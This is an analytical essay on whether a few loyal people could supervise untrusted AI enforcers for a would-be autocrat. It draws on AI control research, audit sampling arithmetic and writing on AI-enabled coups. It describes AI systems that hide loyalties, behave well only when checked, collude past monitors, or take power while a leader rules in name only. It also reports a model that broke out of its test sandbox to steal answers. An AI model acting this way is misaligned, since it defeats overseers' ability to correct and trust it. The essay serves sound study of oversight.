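# AI control as a model for a few trusted people supervising untrusted AI enforcers

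## The problem of supervising AI enforcers with few people

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how people can use an AI system safely even if it may be working against them. It grew out of a practical problem in laboratories, where a few people have to oversee systems that produce far more work than they could read. A ruler would face the same problem if he handed the work of police officers, soldiers and officials to AI systems and kept only a small loyal group to supervise them. He would need fewer people than any ruler before him, but he would depend on machines he could not fully trust. Whether a small group could control these machines affects how likely an illegitimate seizure of power is and what might stop one.

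### Why rulers have needed many people

A ruler who wants his opponents arrested needs people to list them, arrest them, guard them and pay the guards. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even totalitarian states need people to staff their police, intelligence services and army, and that this need limits governments in two ways. If a government antagonises its own forces, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders without attempting a coup. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers, and so has less reason to listen to them, but it still has to spend some of that revenue on keeping the army loyal.

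In December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu's army fired on demonstrators in the Romanian city of Timișoara. Within days, as crowds filled Bucharest, soldiers went over to the protesters. Ceaușescu fled with his wife Elena, but the army ended up holding them in a barracks, and on Christmas Day a firing squad shot them after a very brief trial. The Libertarian Institute's *The Synthetic Killers of Tomorrow’s Tyranny*, an opinion essay, suggests that his rule might not have ended so violently if robots had enforced it, which is a reasonable guess. The case also shows that refusal can come late, since the army had already killed people for Ceaușescu before it deserted him.

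*Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic describes how it wants its AI model Claude to behave, calls the need for cooperation a "natural check" on people who try to grab power. Such people have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply. When enough soldiers, officials and citizens refuse, a clearly illegitimate act becomes difficult or impossible. A ruler can replace one soldier who will not shoot but cannot quickly replace an army, and he may not know beforehand how many refusals would start a general collapse. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds that conscience also limits what people will do, since they will often go only so far in cruelty, whatever their orders.

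None of these writers counts mutinies, and many forces have obeyed to the end. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that ideologies have driven people to genocide. History therefore supports only the modest claim that refusal has been an unreliable but real limit on rulers, who have had to take the possibility into account even in years when nobody refused.

Much refusal is probably quieter than a mutiny, as when a clerk loses a file or a patrol looks the other way. Kulveit and colleagues count this discretion among the things that keep a state tied to the people it governs. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), AI agents that lack this discretion could police online conversation "with ruthless efficiency and zeal", and perfect enforcement could obstruct attempts to reform the law. Disobedience has mattered most with nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control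 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats human control of those weapons as one reason there has been no worldwide nuclear war, and leaves open whether military AI could allow the same kind of disobedience.

### AI enforcers and the core

An AI enforcer is an AI system that decides on or carries out coercion (surveillance, sanctions, detention or force) in place of officials, police or soldiers. Some parts of such systems already exist. For policing, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists street cameras that recognise faces, software that predicts where crimes are likely and systems that automatically flag suspicious behaviour. For warfare, it lists attack drones, automated defences and missile systems that can run with limited or no human oversight. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, argues that AI surveillance is helping authoritarian government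 across the globe and may be pushing democracies towards it. But after a camera matches a face, a person usually still has to make the arrest and can refuse to do so.

This arrangement replaces that person with AI enforcers, which decide and act while a small group of people loyal to a leader, called the core, checks what they do. The leader might be a head of state, a general, or someone who runs an AI company. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI systems loyal to one person or a small group could replace soldiers and civil servants, and later even the allies who helped the leader into power.

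A leader needs a core of trusted people only if his AI enforcers do what he wants nearly all the time and he cannot be sure about the rest. He would hardly need a core if they were perfectly loyal, and it would be foolish to arm them if they were plainly hostile. Kulveit and colleagues write that, "if successfully controlled", AI systems do not build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction, unlike human officials. Much therefore depends on whether the control succeeds. Forethought considers a leader who unwittingly stages a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share his aims. The coup might succeed for a time, until the AI systems seized power themselves.

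A leader could have several reasons to doubt that AI enforcers would obey. Training may have given them aims that nobody intended. Someone, perhaps the developer or a foreign government, may have planted a hidden loyalty in them. Or the developer may have taught them to refuse this kind of work, as Anthropic tries to do when it asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have always required. Writers disagree about whether a few trusted people could manage these risks.

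### What AI control research studies

AI control looks for ways to use a capable AI system safely even if it is trying to undermine its overseers. This is narrower than the engineering sense of control, which usually means keeping a running system on course, often by feedback. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies one frontier of the field as using people and weaker, relatively trusted AI systems together to monitor smarter, untrusted ones.

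In this work, a person or system is "trusted" if the supervisor relies on it not to work against him. An "untrusted" one may turn out to behave well, but the supervisor does not rely on that.

A monitor is an AI system that reads other AI systems' work and flags what looks suspicious. Monitors cost much less than people and can read all of the work, while people can read very little of it. The human audit budget is the number of thorough reviews that the available people can do in a given time, and the audit fraction is the share of all decisions that a person checks thoroughly. Sensitivity is the chance that a reviewer who thoroughly checks a bad decision recognises it as bad, so a reviewer with 80% sensitivity misses one in five of the bad decisions they check.

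Casper and colleagues call the unverified aims of AI overseers a core research gap. In the worst case, AI systems that should check one another collude instead. For instance, a monitor might deliberately let another system's bad decision pass. Correlated failure can look the same from outside but requires no agreement. Several checkers miss the same thing because they are alike, just as two people who learned from the same faulty textbook will make the same mistake in an exam.

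Testing the systems beforehand can't show for certain whether they are loyal either. Casper and colleagues report that models can now often detect that they are being tested, which makes the test results less trustworthy. An AI system's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test is called evaluation awareness. An AI that behaves well in every test may be loyal, or it may behave well only when it recognizes a test.

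### From the laboratory to the core

The parts of the laboratory problem have counterparts in the political one.

| | In an AI laboratory | In the core |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | A capable AI system that may work against its overseers | The AI enforcers |
| Trusted | Staff, and weaker AI systems that they rely on | Members of the core, and any AI checkers that they rely on |
| Scarce | Hours of skilled human review | Hours of review by people who are both skilled and loyal |
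| Failure | A harmful act gets past the overseers | An act that the leader does not want gets past the core, or he loses command of the force |

The comparison is imperfect because "trusted" means different things in the two cases. A laboratory trusts a reviewer not to help the AI do harm, and most people outside the laboratory want the same thing from him. In the core, a trusted person is one who is loyal to the leader, whether or not the leader's cause is legitimate, and most people outside the core may oppose the leader.

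A laboratory that runs short of reviewers can hire more or bring in outside auditors. If the core needs more people, it has to recruit beyond its most loyal members, and each recruit could refuse orders, leak or change sides. Expanding would gradually restore the dependence on other people that the AI enforcers were supposed to end. The core also loses the help of bystanders. Someone who notices an AI system misbehaving in an ordinary company will probably report it, but someone who notices that the leader's AI enforcers have begun to spare his opponents has strong reason to keep quiet.

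What counts as failure also depends on who is judging. An AI enforcer that refuses to fire on a peaceful crowd has failed by the core's standard but done the right thing by the crowd's. Anthropic uses a very similar case, a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, as its model for how Claude should act. Evidence that control methods work is therefore both reassuring and worrying, because a method that lets a careful laboratory get safe work out of an untrusted AI might, in the wrong hands, let a small group act without everyone else's consent.

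### Error and subversion

In this comparison, a decision is wrong when it goes against what the supervisors want, even if what they want is monstrous. If the leader wants a journalist in prison and an AI enforcer lets her go, that counts as a wrong decision.

Some wrong decisions are unintended, as when a camera takes one man for another or software classifies a joke as a threat. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) explains why a regime cannot eliminate such errors by tuning the system. Any system that predicts who is a threat needs a threshold above which it acts. A low threshold catches harmless people and creates a backlash, while a high one leaves real opponents unnoticed. The article describes rulers swinging between the two, with China as its example. Better prediction would ease the choice, but as long as the system makes any mistakes, the regime has to choose which kind it prefers.

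Subversion is a wrong decision that the AI makes on purpose, against its supervisors' wishes, and that it may try to hide. Ordinary errors may cluster, for example in bad light or in an unfamiliar dialect, but not because reviewers aren't looking there. An AI that works against its supervisors, however, can behave perfectly wherever it expects a check and save its one bad decision for a day when it matters. A low rate of wrong decisions in a random sample is therefore good evidence that errors are rare, but much weaker evidence against subversion.

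If an AI enforcer releases the wrong prisoner, its supervisor may find it hard to tell from that case alone whether the cause was an honest mistake or subversion. A subversive AI would presumably prefer acts that pass for honest mistakes. Forethought points out that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems, so a hidden loyalty in one enforcer, unlike the disloyalty of one human soldier, may be shared by thousands of others.

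### Checking before an act and after it

A reviewer can check a decision before or after the AI enforcer carries it out. Checking beforehand can prevent the act but also delays it, which hardly matters for a tax penalty but matters a lot in a riot. Checking afterwards doesn't delay the act, and the reviewer can see the outcome as well as what the AI proposed. However, a later check can only prevent the act from being repeated. The core can still release a prisoner or unfreeze a bank account at that point, but it can't reverse a fatal shooting by an AI enforcer.

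Checks after the fact also assume that the supervisors will still be in charge when they read the report. That is a fair assumption for errors, because they occur one or two at a time and the core can correct the system as it goes. It may not hold for subversion, because if the AI enforcers all turn on the leader at once, the supervisors may lose power before they can act on the report.

### Fifty supervisors and 100,000 decisions

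Suppose a force of AI enforcers makes 100,000 decisions a day about whom to watch, whose account to freeze, whom to detain and when to use force. The core has 50 supervisors, and each can review 20 decisions a day thoroughly. The human audit budget is 50 × 20 = 1,000 reviews a day, and the audit fraction is 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 1%. The numbers are hypothetical, and no real force would treat all decisions alike, but the example gives an idea of the proportions.

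A supervisor who reviews twenty decisions in an eight-hour day, without breaks, has 24 minutes for each. That is enough time to read a file and look at some footage, but hardly enough to find out whether the file is accurate. The AI enforcers make more than one decision every second, day and night. To review every decision at the same pace, the core would need 5,000 supervisors, a hundred times as many as it has, and the leader would again depend on thousands of people who might refuse.

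If the 50 supervisors check decisions before the enforcers act, they can hold back 1,000 a day while the other 99,000 go ahead unseen. Making every decision wait for approval would limit the whole force to 1,000 acts a day. If the supervisors check afterwards, the force keeps its speed, but no person ever reviews 99 in 100 decisions. A monitor could read all 100,000 and pick out the ones that most need a person's attention. The supervisors would still do 1,000 reviews a day, probably on better-chosen cases, and would rely on the monitor for every decision it did not flag.

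## Four views on whether a small core could hold an AI force

Writers on AI enforcers disagree about what would happen to a core like these fifty supervisors. Some think a leader with loyal AI would barely need them. Another view is that the supervisors might be able to control AI they don't trust by checking enough of its work. Some political scientists expect power to pass to the engineers who keep the systems running and to whoever still has to make the arrests. The leader might also give his AI so much power that he rules in name only. These views start from different assumptions about how loyal the AI is and how much of the work it has taken over, so more than one could come true, in different countries or at different times.

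### Loyal AI would make most people unnecessary

In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that would outdo the best human experts in weapons development, strategy, administration and hacking. It would also control robots that could do a soldier's job. A leader with such AI would no longer need the support of soldiers, civil servants or workers. Even a general strike might not hurt him much, because AI could do the strikers' jobs as well.

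Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run one to ten billion copies of a system that matches a human worker, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Working day and night, about five times a person's hours, the copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Each copy may well need more computation than that, but even a thousandth of 5 billion would be five million workers, more than any country now has under arms. A leader also would not have to replace his whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other forces from intervening.

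The report describes two ways such a workforce could come to serve one person. In the first, which it calls singular loyalty, the AI openly puts the orders of a leader or a small group above everything else. Forethought does not expect this by default, since there would be pressure to make military and government AI obey the law, and many people would be watching. But it could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a country in a stand-off with a rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots' later choices favour him, even when his orders are illegal.

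A secretly loyal AI appears to serve the law and the public while working for someone else. The head of an AI company might replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would help design the one after it and pass the loyalty on. Eventually an army might buy robots that pass every security test and still answer to him. Forethought points out that researchers have already built demonstrations of "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. It thinks hidden loyalties are most likely to come from the leaders of AI projects, especially if their systems are far more advanced than the inspectors'.

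Secret loyalty helps only the person to whom the AI is loyal. A general who seized power with such robots might believe that he had a loyal army when the robots were loyal to someone else. His core could inspect the robots' work for months and see nothing wrong, because the robots would have no reason to disobey the general until that other person gave an order. This risk is a good reason for a leader to keep some people, even though the report that raises it also makes the best case for doing without them.

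In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) considers what happens to an army when machines replace its people. He describes an army as a network that passes orders downwards. The people at each level break their orders into smaller ones for those below, so "Take and hold this island" becomes orders to steer a ship to certain coordinates or prepare the landing craft. The network works because nearly everyone obeys, but each person keeps a little independence. An officer can question an order that doesn't fit what he sees, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. If somebody near the top goes wrong, this independence can stop the damage from spreading to everyone below.

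Machines that obey perfectly would remove that protection, and Torges thinks this has begun at the bottom of the chain of command. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed plane and take directions from it, replacing human wingmen who could have hesitated. Larger drones may soon take a broad order, such as suppressing the air defences in one area, and divide the work among a swarm, so that the human only gives orders to the lead drone. Nothing in principle stops this process from continuing upwards until one person commands an entirely automatic army.

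If an unlawful order has to pass through five officers, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing it, the order gets past all five about 59% of the time (0.9^5). With one officer it gets through 90% of the time, and with none it always does. Real officers watch one another, so they will often all obey or all refuse, and the true figures could be quite different. But the example shows why removing people from the middle of a chain could matter even if very few of them would have refused.

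Torges concludes that if a handful of positions control most of the force, whoever takes over those positions gains control of the force. He says a foreign enemy might try this by hacking in, an insider by staging a coup, and the AI itself if its aims differ from those of its owners. A leader with a perfectly obedient army would still have to ensure that it obeyed the right person. Torges proposes safeguards drawn from nuclear command, but a commander has more reason to want the ones that protect his control than the ones that limit it.

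*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post in Forethought's newsletter and on the forum LessWrong, estimates a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

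That estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century. It also assumes that researchers have solved the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who gave an even chance to both holding would get about 11.5% from this argument (half of 23%), plus whatever risk remains in the other cases. The 23% leaves out the possibility that a few people could control AI they distrust, so it is not evidence that they could. nonplus acknowledges that the ranges are wide and that the figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The figure is useful mostly as a record of what one informed person believes. The threshold of 25 is also stricter than it looks, because a core of fifty would count only if fewer than half its members had any real say.

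These three arguments all come from Forethought or its newsletter, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among three separate groups would. They are strongest on what would follow if a leader had loyal AI, and I think few critics would dispute much of that part. Loyal AI would make a large core unnecessary even if the leader didn't know it was loyal and, out of fear, kept the core for years to watch the enforcers. Another leader with an identical core might rely on AI that looked the same but was disloyal, and lose power.

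### A core could check AI that it does not trust

None of the writers on the other three views argues that a ruler could keep control of AI he distrusts by checking its work. Torges comes closest when he notes that commanders have reason to protect themselves against misaligned systems. The case for this view therefore has to come from AI control research and from some obvious differences between machines and people.

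Much of what police officers do leaves no trace except their own reports. An AI enforcer can record everything its cameras show, every message it receives, and everything it does, to the second. A supervisor who hears a complaint in March about an arrest in January could look at what the enforcer saw at the time. No secret police force has had that kind of access to its officers, yet those forces functioned even with men who stole, drank and lied to their superiors. The enforcer must be unable to alter the record, and even then the record may not show why the AI acted as it did.

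Supervisors can also rerun an AI system's decision, which they can't do with a human officer's. They can give a saved copy of the system the same file a hundred times, changing the name or district each time. Suppose an enforcer has released a prisoner whom the leader wanted to keep. If the copy releases about the same share of prisoners whatever the name on the file, the cause was probably an ordinary error. If it releases only members of one opposition party, supervisors have much more reason to worry. Reruns could therefore help show whether a wrong decision was a mistake or deliberate, which a single case cannot settle. They help much less if the AI can tell a rerun from a real case.

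An AI monitor's attention also doesn't lapse, however many decisions it has read. Human regimes have had to employ people to watch other people, and more people to watch the watchers, and each of them needed a salary and could be disloyal. If an AI monitor were good and honest, the core could double the size of the force without recruiting anyone.

The best argument for the core is probably that its enforcers may be copies of one another. Human police officers differ, so a commander who finds that one of them takes bribes learns little about the others. If 5,000 AI enforcers are copies of one system, a weakness that supervisors find in one copy will probably be in the rest, and once they have a remedy they can apply it to every copy. Supervisors may therefore understand the 99% of decisions that nobody reads better than they would in a human force. But the same similarity could also ruin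 the core, because copies that shared a hidden loyalty could act together without exchanging messages, and supervisors who looked for plotting between them would find none.

A ruler might also have lower standards than an AI company, which is supposed to care about any serious harm its systems do. He may not care much if his enforcers detain a few hundred harmless people, so long as the enforcers don't turn on him. His fifty supervisors could then ignore most ordinary errors and spend their reviews on the decisions that could bring him down, such as the movement of armed units or the protection of his own house. This advantage has limits, because the detainees' families may turn against him.

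AI laboratories have had trouble containing their own models. In *Essays*, Schneier (2026) describes how OpenAI tested an unreleased model's hacking ability in July. OpenAI had switched off the model's safety filters against hacking, so it confined the model to an isolated environment with no internet access. The model broke out and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. It carried out thousands of actions over a weekend and at first looked like a skilled criminal group. OpenAI's staff were experts who knew the test was risky and had prepared for it. People did work out what had happened, so the incident doesn't show that checking is hopeless. But they worked it out only afterwards, and a ruler whose armed enforcers broke loose for a weekend might be killed or overthrown before anyone understood what had happened.

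### The leader would depend on engineers and on whoever still makes the arrests

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at a Russian state television channel, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign telling viewers that they were being lied to. Gunitsky and Schneier open their 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The AI Autocrat*, with this protest. Two years after the protest, Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian network RT, said that some of her presenters did not exist and were generated by AI. Such presenters won't protest on air as Ovsyannikova did, and Simonyan seemed pleased that they needed no salary and that the police would never search their homes.

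In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that a dictator needs capable people, but the most capable are also the most dangerous. A general who wins wars is well placed to start a coup. Dictators have therefore often preferred loyal but mediocre people, and have governed badly as a result. AI seems to offer a way out, either by watching officials more closely or by replacing them. Russia's minister for digital development has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents run half of its federal government's operations within two years.

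Gunitsky argues that a ruler who uses AI to stop depending on thousands of unreliable people ends up depending on the few who build, maintain and retrain it. The ruler understands these few less well, and their work is too technical for him to judge. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Rome's emperors and auctioned off the throne in AD 193. The engineers decide which threats the system flags and which reports reach the ruler, and they can change the software that picks out people for arrest without anyone in the palace noticing.

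The danger would be greatest in a crisis. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely instead on sorted messages, filtered camera feeds and a dashboard. Engineers who had made a deal with his rival could betray him without attacking him, by letting the alerts arrive a few hours late. Gunitsky notes that the praetorians similarly abandoned Nero for somebody else rather than killing him.

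In the example of the fifty supervisors, suppose that five maintain the monitor and the other 45 review the decisions it picks out. If the five made the monitor slightly less sensitive to one kind of case, the 45 would never see those cases, even if they were all devoted to the leader and very good at their work. They would still do 900 careful reviews a day. The leader's safety would then depend on five members of his core of fifty, and he might not know which five.

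Gunitsky cites Russia as evidence that regimes already take this problem seriously. When computer specialists began to leave in 2022, the government deferred their conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages rather than threatening them. When it mobilised men for the war later that year, it excused IT workers altogether. He suggests that a regime cannot tell beforehand which few engineers it will need, so it has to keep thousands of them happy. That seems right, but the example shows only that Russia badly wanted to keep its programmers, which a country at war and under sanctions might want for economic reasons. The comparison with Rome is still a forecast, because no group of engineers has yet used an AI system to bring down a dictator.

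Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI themselves and will have to rent it. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will control the giant data centre that the United Arab Emirates is building in Abu Dhabi, so Gunitsky expects the country's digital praetorians to answer partly to Washington. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of the month. A ruler whose enforcers ran on those models would have had no police for much of June. Rulers have long hired foreign guards in the hope that outsiders would not plot with local rivals, but an order from abroad could not have stopped all of a Byzantine emperor's guards at once.

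This view depends on the engineers remaining necessary. Gunitsky says that AI systems will not run themselves "at least for the foreseeable future", though he also mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him they soon would. If AI could maintain and retrain the enforcers, the ruler could dismiss the engineers. But he would then depend on the AI that replaced them, and he would not understand its work any better than he understood theirs.

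Enforcement is harder to automate than surveillance. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, points out that "seeing is not enforcing". The title borrows a delivery companies' term for the last stretch to the customer's door, which is often the most expensive. A camera can identify a protester in a second, but someone then has to arrest her and keep her locked up. Lian argues that rulers still rely on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. Better surveillance could even make this problem worse for rulers. If cameras find ten times as many offenders, the police have ten times as many arrests to make, and ten times as many chances to refuse.

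One answer is that AI can also watch the police. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that autocrats will use it to root out officials who work slowly, leak or refuse to cooperate, whom she regards as quiet defenders of democracy. According to Gunitsky, a Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Officials disliked the system and pressed local governments to drop it, and in 2019 those governments began to do so. The system could catch officials, as Nagawa fears, but they still had enough power to force its withdrawal. I read this as support for Lian, though corrupt local officials may be easier to appease than officials who spare dissidents.

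Lian's argument applies best to governments as they are now, which use AI for surveillance and people for enforcement. It weakens as machines become able to make more arrests on their own, and an armed force of AI enforcers would be an attempt to remove the reliance on people altogether. People would still have to repair the robots, supply the parts and keep the power on. They could refuse to work, even though they would not be the ones ordered to shoot.

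### The leader might be master in name only

A leader who seizes power with AI has to give it weapons, access to networks, and the planning of an operation that may last only a few days. In ordinary times, many people could notice if the AI began to use these things for itself. But most people would oppose the seizure, so the leader can't easily ask them to help him control the AI. He has to keep them out of it or use the AI against them. He would therefore have the fewest people to watch the AI just when he was giving it the most power, and an AI with aims of its own would have an excellent opportunity to pursue them.

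In a related argument, the historian Yuval Noah Harari suggests in his book *Nexus* (2024) that an AI seeking power might find it easier to get in a dictatorship than in a democracy. In a dictatorship it would have to manipulate only one suspicious man at the top. In a democracy it would have to deal with courts, newspapers, a parliament and an opposition, and winning over one of them would not be enough. A dictator has usually spent years removing the institutions that could have exposed the manipulation.

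The AI could take control without arresting him. He might go on signing orders and receiving ambassadors while the AI chose which problems he saw and which solutions he was offered. As long as he and the AI wanted the same things, neither he nor anyone else could tell whether he was in charge. It would become clear only if he insisted on something the AI opposed. A clever AI might prevent this by persuading him in advance or by letting him win on matters it didn't care about.

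People who accept this much still disagree about whether a successful coup would prove that the AI was loyal. If an AI took over a country on a man's instructions and then handed him the power, that is some reason to think it was loyal, since it could have kept the power for itself. But it might have kept him on because he was useful. Foreign governments may prefer to deal with a human president, and an AI that controlled one country might still need people while it gathered strength for something larger. A leader who has ruled comfortably for a year therefore has weaker evidence of his AI's loyalty than he may think, and that evidence improves only once the AI could clearly do without him.

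I find the claim about opposition less convincing for a leader who already holds office. Fifty supporters in a country of fifty million is one person in a million, and even hated dictators have found far more than that. A head of state also starts with a security service, while the head of an AI company might have to build a core in secret. Both would lack loyal people who understand AI well enough to catch it misbehaving. The argument is therefore strongest against someone who has to act quickly with a few mostly non-technical followers. Someone who could wait and recruit would be in a better position, but the longer he waited, the more people would know about his plans.

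It also applies only to AI that looks loyal, so a leader who has tested his AI, watched it carefully and found nothing wrong is the most likely to end up in charge only in name.

### Where the views part

These writers disagree least about ordinary errors. Loyal AI can still mistake one person for another, and bad photographs would cause this problem whether a ruler kept his power or lost it to his engineers. But if fifty people could not keep such errors to a tolerable rate, a small core would fail long before plots became a concern. Regimes may also be able to hide many errors for a time. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls one method the "panopticon bluff", after an imagined prison whose inmates behave because a guard might always be watching. People who believe the cameras never miss will behave even if the cameras are poor, but the bluff becomes harder to keep up each time the police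 arrest the wrong person.

Deliberate subversion matters far more to the case for checking. The core could control AI enforcers it didn't trust if those trying to betray the leader would probably be caught at the first or second attempt, but probably not if they could wait for one decisive day and act together. Torges's picture of the chain of command makes this risk worse, because a single successful act near the top could turn the whole force against the leader.

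The argument about digital praetorians also depends partly on how much a few people can read and understand. Supervisors who could follow the technical work themselves would notice if an engineer had tampered with the alerts, but they would miss it if they had only 24 minutes for each case and accepted the monitor's choice of cases without checking it. The core's members would read hundreds of good decisions every week, so it matters a lot whether people can still catch rare bad ones after reading that many.

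A monitor that missed the same problems as the enforcers, or helped them hide problems, would add very little, however many decisions it read. The core would then need either more people, with the risks they bring, or a different kind of AI checker. A ruler who rents his enforcers from one foreign company might struggle to find a checker that was independent of them. He could try a second company, but it might have built its system in a similar way and be based in a country with similar views about dictators.

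The sharpest disagreement is about the AI's honesty and obedience. Forethought's picture of a leader who needs almost nobody and the picture of a leader who rules in name only describe the same coup, with the same weapons and the same small group. They differ mainly in the AI's goals. Between these two possibilities, the AI might refuse some orders and carry out others, as some developers intend and as researchers have begun to test, or it might obey in ways that nobody wanted. Schneier and Barath Raghavan compare AI systems to the genies of old stories, and give the example of an AI agent that got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Neither that agent nor an enforcer that cleared a public square with the same disregard for other people would be disloyal, but the enforcer might well bring down its leader's government.

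Finally, the members of the core may not stay loyal to the leader or to one another. If AI made their allies unnecessary, as Forethought expects, the members would have reason to fear that it would make them unnecessary too, and the engineers among them would know how to act on that fear. A leader could try to control the AI alone, but then he would have to supervise all of it himself. If he thoroughly reviewed twenty decisions a day, he would see one in 5,000.

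## How many decisions must be checked to find errors

The fifty supervisors in the running example can read only 1% of the AI enforcers' decisions, but that is enough to learn roughly how often the enforcers make mistakes. Polling companies similarly question a thousand voters to estimate what millions think. Catching the individual mistakes is much harder, because nearly all of them are among the decisions that nobody reads.

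### The chance of finding at least one error

Call the share of wrong decisions p and the reviewers' sensitivity s. A decision that a supervisor picks at random is wrong with probability p, and if it is wrong, the supervisor recognises it with probability s. One review therefore finds an error with probability ps and finds none with probability 1 − ps. The chance that n reviews in a row find none is (1 − ps)^n, so the chance of finding at least one error is:

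1 − (1 − ps)^n

This assumes that supervisors pick decisions at random and never mistake a good decision for a bad one. It also assumes that errors are as common among checked decisions as among unchecked ones, which would be false if the AI misbehaved only where it expected no check.

Suppose that 0.1% of decisions are wrong (p = 0.001) and the supervisors catch every error they review (s = 1). Their 1,000 daily reviews then have a 1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63% chance of finding at least one error. For a 95% chance, they need 2,995 reviews, or three days' work. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/(ps) reviews.

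The total number of decisions does not appear in the formula, though it has a small effect. Supervisors do not review the same decision twice, so each correct decision they review makes the next one slightly more likely to be wrong. The hypergeometric distribution accounts for this. If D of N decisions are wrong, supervisors who review n of them and judge every one correctly find at least one error with probability 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 1,000 reviews of 100,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, this gives 63.4%, while the simpler formula gives 63.2%.

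The table uses the exact formula, with perfect reviewers and 0.1% of decisions wrong.

| Decisions a day | Wrong decisions | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 2,590 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 100 | about 2,950 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 2,990 | 0.3% |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | about 2,990 | 0.03% |

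If a force grew from 100,000 decisions a day to ten million, the core would need less than 2% more reviews to be equally sure of the force's error rate. The simple formula fails only for small forces. For the force in the top row, it gives 2,995 reviews when there are only 1,000 decisions to check.

The size of the force does matter if the number of errors is fixed. If the enforcers make one terrible mistake a day, the chance that a supervisor reviews it is the audit fraction, which is 1% in the running example. If the force grew tenfold and the core stayed the same size, that chance would fall to 0.1%.

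### One error in a hundred

With 0.1% of decisions wrong, the enforcers make about 100 errors a day. The supervisors review one decision in 100, so on average they catch one of these errors and miss 99. Real reviewers also miss some of the errors they examine, because their attention and time are limited. The next table shows the results if they recognise only 70% of the wrong decisions they review.

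| | Perfect reviewers | 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 1,000 reviews find at least one error | 63% | 50% |
| Reviews needed for a 95% chance | 2,995 | 4,279 |
| Errors caught a day, out of about 100 | 1 | 0.7 |

In a month the core's fifty people could review 30,000 of the three million decisions. Perfect supervisors would find about 30 errors and could infer that the true error rate was probably between 0.07% and 0.14%, which is a useful estimate. The enforcers would also have made about 2,970 errors in the decisions that nobody reviewed. Supervisors with 70% sensitivity would find only about 21 of the 30 errors, and if they believed they had missed none, they would report a rate of 0.07%. They could correct this by dividing by 0.7, but only if they knew their own sensitivity.

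To catch 95 of each day's 100 errors, supervisors who recognized every error they read would have to check 95,000 decisions, which would take 4,750 supervisors. If they recognized only 70% of the errors they read, even 5,000 supervisors checking every decision once would miss 30 errors a day.

The core is better off than these numbers suggest if many errors have the same cause. If one fault produced 70 of the 100 daily errors, supervisors with 70% sensitivity would have a 97% chance of finding at least one error it caused within a week. If they understood what had gone wrong, they could search the records for similar cases and repair every copy of the system. Sampling also shows sudden changes quickly. If a software update raised the error rate from 0.1% to 1%, the same supervisors would go from finding fewer than one error a day to finding about seven. But a fault that affects only a few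 people can last for months without appearing in a sample.

### How auditors decide how many checks are enough

Auditors have long had to judge huge numbers of payments by checking a few dozen. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) publishes for audits of federal agencies, has auditors set several values before choosing a sample, mainly the highest rate of mistakes they would accept (the tolerable rate), the rate they expect to find, and how confident they want to be.

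With a tolerable error rate of 5% and 90% confidence, an auditor who expects no mistakes can check 45 items and rely on the control if all 45 are correct. If 5% of all items were wrong, the chance of picking 45 correct ones in a row would be 0.95^45, or just under 10%. An auditor who expects a few mistakes can check 78 items and accept one mistake, or check 158 and accept four. For 95% confidence with no mistakes, GAO gives 58 items, one fewer than the formula above gives. These figures are for populations of more than 5,000 items, but population size generally makes little difference unless the sample is more than a tenth of the population.

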